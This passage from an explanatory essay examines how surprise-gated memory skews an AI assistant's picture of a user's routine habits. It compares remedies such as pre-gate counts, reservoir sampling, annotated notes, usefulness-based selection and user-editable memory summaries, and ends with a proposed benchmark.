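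Giving each person a separate memory would prevent these mix-ups, but it would make norms harder to learn. The assistant can tell that encryption is the legal team's rule, not one lawyer's quirk, only by comparing what several lawyers do. It also needs to know who has the authority to waive a rule. If the head of sales lets a colleague skip a check, the assistant can't infer from that what the legal team allows.

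## How can an agent keep surprises without losing the routine?

An agent can remember both surprises and routine by counting every event before the gate filters them, saving a random sample of events alongside the surprises, and noting why each exception happened. These measures take little storage, but they only help if the language model uses the extra information, and in some tests models ignored it. OpenAI and Google have taken another approach in their products, letting users read and edit a summary of what the assistant remembers about them.

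### Counting before the gate

For the office user, the assistant could store the line "970 reviewed, 30 sent at once," which gives the exact base rate however few requests it stores in detail. A counter serves the same purpose as the dash that Shannon wrote for each correct guess, but takes less space. Keeping this one may not require a language model. If the assistant uses one tool to show a draft and another to send a message, a simple program can count the calls.

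Other counts need a model to classify each request, and its mistakes distort rare categories most. If the model misclassified 2 per cent of requests of each kind, it would count about 49 immediate sends instead of 30. That would put the estimate at 4.9 per cent, well above the true 3 per cent but much closer to it than the gated store's 58 per cent.

The bigger weakness is that someone has to choose the categories in advance. Counting every combination of features doesn't solve this. Ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the recipient is a lawyer and whether the message has an attachment, make 1,024 combinations, more than the number of requests. A lifetime total also hides change. If the user hired a deputy after the thousandth request and had the next 50 messages sent immediately, the overall rate would rise only from 3 to 7.6 per cent. Monthly totals would show the change much sooner.

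An agent can choose categories later if it keeps brief records of ordinary days. In *Proactive Memory for Event-Driven LLM Agents*, a language model turns each day's events into short records, which the system checks against the original events. After seven records, the model proposes regularities and the system tests them by counting. The system uses a regularity only if the behaviour followed the trigger on at least three days and on at least half of the days when the trigger occurred. The behaviour must also have been at least as common on days with the trigger as in general.

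Removing this test made the system worse at choosing when to offer help. Its F1 score fell from 48.8 to 42.7 in a sports setting, from 58.6 to 54.4 in a home setting and from 55.4 to 48.1 in a software setting.

### A random sample beside the surprises

With a random sample of past events, the assistant can estimate how common something was even if nobody thought to count it. Since the assistant doesn't know in advance how many requests it will handle, it needs a sampling method that doesn't depend on the total. *How Relevant is Selective Memory Population in Lifelong Language Learning?* (2022) includes one called reservoir sampling. To keep M records, a program stores the first M events. It then stores the Nth event with probability M/N, replacing a stored record chosen at random. At any point, every event so far is equally likely to be in the store.

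With room for 20 records, the assistant would have on average 19.4 requests to check and 0.6 immediate sends after 1,000 requests. It would have no immediate sends 54 per cent of the time. The assistant could learn from this sample what she usually changes in a draft, but almost nothing about when she waives her review.

The assistant can combine the two methods by, for example, using 60 of its 100 records for a random sample and 40 for the most surprising of the remaining requests. Suppose the immediate sends are the most surprising requests. The table compares this split with using either method alone. The last column gives the usual 95 per cent margin of error for something she does to 40 per cent of the drafts she checks, such as shortening them.

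| How the assistant fills 100 records | Immediate sends | Requests to check | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise only | 30 | 70, all unusual | Unknown |
| Random only | 3 | 97 | 10 points |
| 60 random, 40 by surprise | 30 | 70, of which 58 are a fair sample | 13 points |

The mixed store has every exception, and its estimates of routine behaviour are only slightly less precise than a fully random store's. A different split would suit a user with more exceptions or a designer who cared more about rare events. *MLC-Agent* (2025), which describes a design for simulated agents, instead recommends reserving a share of the stored memories for rare ones.

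A mixed store can still mislead a careless reader, because immediate sends make up 30 per cent of its records. Each record therefore needs a label showing which rule saved it, and the agent should estimate rates only from the random sample. Inverse-probability weighting fails if the gate never stores routine events, but the random sample fixes this by giving every request at least a 6 per cent chance of being stored, so a routine record from the sample can count as about 17 requests.

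Some evidence from machine learning supports keeping representative examples. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a comparison where methods that chose diverse examples did better than methods that chose the ones a model was least sure of. But Hazard and colleagues stored surprising examples because they wanted the store to reflect both how often each kind of example occurred and how past tasks had shaped the model's training. A designer might reasonably train a model on the surprising records and estimate users' habits from the randomly chosen ones.

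Reservoir sampling is slow to reflect change. If the user switched to immediate sending after 1,000 requests, the next 100 would make up only 9 per cent of the reservoir. Keeping a separate sample for each month would help. Keeping only the latest events seems a poor substitute. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, two language models that saw a user's ten most recent sessions chose the right action 25.0 and 27.2 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Random samples also reduce privacy, because the assistant has to keep ordinary messages it would otherwise have no reason to keep.

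### Notes that include the circumstances

Counts and samples don't explain why an exception happened. For the quotation the user sent unseen in March, a fuller note might contain:

- **Event:** She had a quotation sent without seeing the draft.
- **Reason:** The client was about to stop accepting bids.
- **Usual practice:** She checks about 97 drafts in 100.
- **Scope:** This quotation only.
- **Selection:** The gate stored it as surprising, and stores 90 per cent of such events.

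The reason makes it harder to mistake the event for a general preference, and the scope makes it harder to treat a single waiver as standing permission. The usual practice gives the base rate even if a search returns nothing else. The last line lets a later reader correct for the gate's bias toward surprises.

*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested similar notes, but without a base rate or an inclusion probability. For each new request, a trained language model reads the user's history and writes the relevant claims about her, along with the evidence for each claim, the situations in which it applies, and whether it is active, replaced or withdrawn. For instance, the model marks an instruction to add oat milk to one delivery as applying only to that delivery.

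On a set of 5,000 questions about users' preferences, this method scored 53.7 per cent with one agent and 48.4 per cent with another, nearly five points above the best competing memory system in each case. Agents that read the full history did better, at 56.9 and 52.7 per cent. The labels added little, as a version trained to write plain notes without them scored 1.3 points lower with the first agent and 1.9 points lower with the second.

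A smaller experiment by Lu and colleagues suggests why. They wrote short histories on ten topics and changed one detail at a time. When the user had withdrawn a preference, the notes recorded this in all ten cases, but one agent answered correctly only once and the other only twice. In other cases, a preference applied only when the user was with her partner, and the question was about when she was alone. The first agent got all ten of these right with labels and seven without them. The second got only two right, even with labels.

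*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found the same kind of failure in a conversation about music. An agent recognised that the user was now asking about Indian classical theory, but still linked its answer to her old interest in Pacific Island texts and rhythms. Lu and colleagues argue against deleting withdrawn preferences instead of labelling them, because the agent would then be unable to recognise a preference when it came up again in other words.

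Labels also need supporting evidence. *BehaviorMem* (2026) describes a memory for online shopping that links each inference about a user to the events that support it. A claim that the user checks her drafts would have almost nothing to link to if a surprise gate had discarded the checks. A count of the checks and a few randomly chosen examples would be enough to support the claim.

Writing such notes takes extra computing. Lu and colleagues' notes were typically 515 tokens long, compared with about 32,000 for the full history, but writing them took roughly 17 seconds of graphics processor time per request.

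### Choosing by usefulness

Another option is to store or retrieve whatever will be most useful later. In *AdaMem* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a plain-English policy for each person the user deals with. One policy might be to remember a manager's final decisions, and another to remember a partner's emotional reactions. The model follows these policies when it decides what to store, and revises them each week using the user's feedback on its answers.

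In a test on five invented stories, each covering ten weeks and followed by 100 questions, AdaMem answered 84.35 per cent of the questions correctly on average. Mem0, a widely used memory system, answered 80.0 per cent correctly, and AdaMem stored 9 per cent fewer items. In a test with 20 stories, AdaMem's lead shrank to 1.45 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

The policies helped mostly by keeping what mattered and were much less effective at keeping other things out. AdaMem stored more than 92 per cent of the facts the user cared about but rejected only 18 to 20 per cent of the distracting ones, while Mem0 rejected 10 to 11 per cent. The right policy was also hard to learn when the user gave correct answers without saying what she wanted remembered. In those cases, 46 per cent of the significant changes to a policy moved it away from her real preference, and only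 37 per cent moved it closer.

Chen and colleagues also tested AdaMem on personal conversations mixed with up to five times as much routine traffic. AdaMem stored 14 to 19 per cent less than Mem0 and found the relevant facts more often. But the routine requests came from a public dataset and had nothing to do with the user, and no test question depended on them. The test therefore measured how well AdaMem handles irrelevant requests, but not whether it notices a user's habits.

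Selecting by usefulness can introduce bias, because the policy learns from the questions people ask. The office user might ask why a particular message was sent before she saw it, but she has little reason to ask how often she checks her drafts. A policy trained on her questions could favour exceptions, as a surprise gate does. *Toward an Unbiased Collective Memory for Efficient LLM-Based Agentic 6G Cross-Domain Management* (2025) warns of a different problem, "success bias", which arises when a memory gives priority to experiences that turned out well. If an assistant counted every unreviewed message that drew no complaint as a success, it would collect examples that support sending without review.

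Fisher, Neville and Park (2026), in *Response-Aware User Memory Selection for LLM Personalization*, select at the moment of answering. Their method, RUMS, looks for the facts about a user that make the model most certain of its answer. For a request x and a set of facts S, the score is

U(S) = H(Y | x) − H(Y | x, S)

where H is the entropy of the model's possible answers Y. If someone asks where to have lunch, knowing that she is in Austin rules out most of the world's restaurants, so her location scores highly. To estimate the entropy, the system generates five answers and averages the model's uncertainty about each successive token. If no set of facts reduces it enough, the system uses none. Because this is slow, Fisher and colleagues used the scores to train a much smaller model that makes the selection directly.

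On invented requests, the better of two such models found 89 per cent of the facts that most human judges had chosen, and 60 per cent of its selections matched theirs. GPT-4, given a few examples, found 65 per cent of the judges' choices, and 53 per cent of its selections matched. On real requests, the small model again found more of the judges' choices (60 per cent against 39), but it also selected more facts that they hadn't chosen. It cut the cost of including user facts by about 95 per cent compared with putting all fifty in every prompt. However, when GPT-4 answered real requests, an automatic judge preferred the answers written with all fifty facts slightly more often.

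A note scores higher the more certain it makes the model, even if the note is false. Suppose the assistant has no idea whether to show the user a draft, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. A correct note that she checks 97 per cent of drafts lowers this to 0.19 bits, a gain of 0.81. A false note that she always wants messages sent at once might make the assistant 99 per cent sure that it should send, a gain of 0.92, so the false note would score higher. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only if the model's probabilities match what people find useful. Their theory also assumes that a user's preferences don't change.

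### Building a picture from many conversations

ChatGPT's first memory feature, which OpenAI launched in April 2024, wrote notes only during a conversation and depended on strong cues. OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT to remember that she is travelling to Singapore in July. Someone who checks every draft gives no such cue, so although the feature didn't use surprise to choose what to save, it could miss routine behaviour in a similar way.

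In April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a background process called dreaming, which uses a user's past chats to write and revise ChatGPT's memories of her. A more capable version began rolling out in June 2026. It can save information that the user never asked ChatGPT to remember and update it over time, so a note that she is going to Singapore becomes a note that she went. If the process draws on ordinary conversations as well as striking ones, it could serve as the slow system in the theory of complementary learning systems. But each rewrite could also lose a rare instruction, as in Du's example of the production database. OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcement how the process weighs a repeated habit against a single memorable request.

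OpenAI evaluates memory on whether ChatGPT carries useful context into new chats, follows the user's preferences and constraints, and stays current. One test checks whether a user who said she is vegetarian gets vegetarian meal suggestions. The company reports progress on all three measures, but none of them tests whether ChatGPT is right about how often a user does something. A vegetarian normally wants every meal to be vegetarian, so a single statement is enough. The office user's preference has exceptions, and ChatGPT could do well on all three measures even if it wrongly estimated that she waives her review half the time.

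### What users can correct

ChatGPT shows users a summary of its memories. They can correct the summary, add to it, and tell ChatGPT which topics to bring up and when. Google began rolling out a similar page for Gemini in November 2026. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* that the page sorts details into categories such as work, relationships and preferences. Users can edit or delete these details and view past changes. Google officially limits the feature to adult subscribers in the United States, but Keverenge found it working on a free account outside the country.

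These pages are a good way to catch false statements. A user who reads in the summary that she prefers messages to go out without review can see that it's wrong and delete it. A missing habit is harder to notice because nothing on the page points to it. Kemmelmeier's students likewise recognised nearly all of Bob's acts when they saw them again, but recalled far fewer unaided. The user may also think her habit is too obvious to mention, or not know she has it, as with the phrases she tends to soften in a draft.

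A memory entry can be accurate and still mislead. A user who usually reviews drafts would probably leave "In March she had a quotation sent without review" alone because it is true. She could find errors more easily if the summary listed what the assistant plans to do by default and the counts behind each plan, such as "Show every draft before sending (970 of 1,000 so far)". If the assistant had missed the habit, she could spot the wrong plan and correct it.

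### A test with known habits

No published study seems to have compared what an agent believes about a user's habits when surprise-gated, random and full memories have the same budget. The robot experiments by Gorlo and colleagues compared surprise with random selection at equal budgets, but their questions were about recordings of places and events. Zhang and colleagues' HABIT-Bench has users with known habits, but none of its questions are about rates, and the memory methods had different budgets.

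A test that combined the two could work as follows:

1. Write a program that simulates users with known rates. Some should waive their review 3 per cent of the time, some 20 and some 50, so that an agent can't do well by always answering "rarely". Give some exceptions a reason, such as a deadline, and have some users change their habits halfway through.
2. Feed the same 1,000 requests per user to each memory: one gated by surprise, one random, one mixed, and one that compresses the full history. Give each the same number of tokens. Add an agent with no memory and one that can read the whole history, to show the worst and best results to expect.
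3. Ask each agent how often the user waives her review, and compare its answer with the true rate.
4. Give the agent new messages to handle, with and without deadlines. Count the messages it wrongly sends unseen and the drafts it shows needlessly.
5. Ask about particular exceptions too, since that is where a surprise-gated memory should do best.

In the fourth step, researchers could use Dabas and colleagues' neutral memories as a control. Without them, researchers might blame the selection rule for a change that any extra text in the prompt would cause. They should also repeat the test with several language models. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) points out that researchers can run an agent many times under controlled changes, but that its behaviour may differ with each new version of the model.

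If a user waives her review 3 per cent of the time and the gate works like the one in the earlier example, an agent that takes its surprise-gated records at face value would estimate that she waives it about 58 per cent of the time. An agent with 100 random records should be within a few points of the truth. If the first agent also answered close to 3 per cent, and was equally accurate for users whose true rate was 50 per cent, it would have corrected for the gate, and the bias would matter much less in practice than the arithmetic suggests.

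The test would be inexpensive. At Claude Fable 5.1's list price, and assuming 100 tokens per request, the agent that rereads the full history for each question would cost about $600 to answer twenty questions about each of thirty users. The agents with small memories would cost far less.
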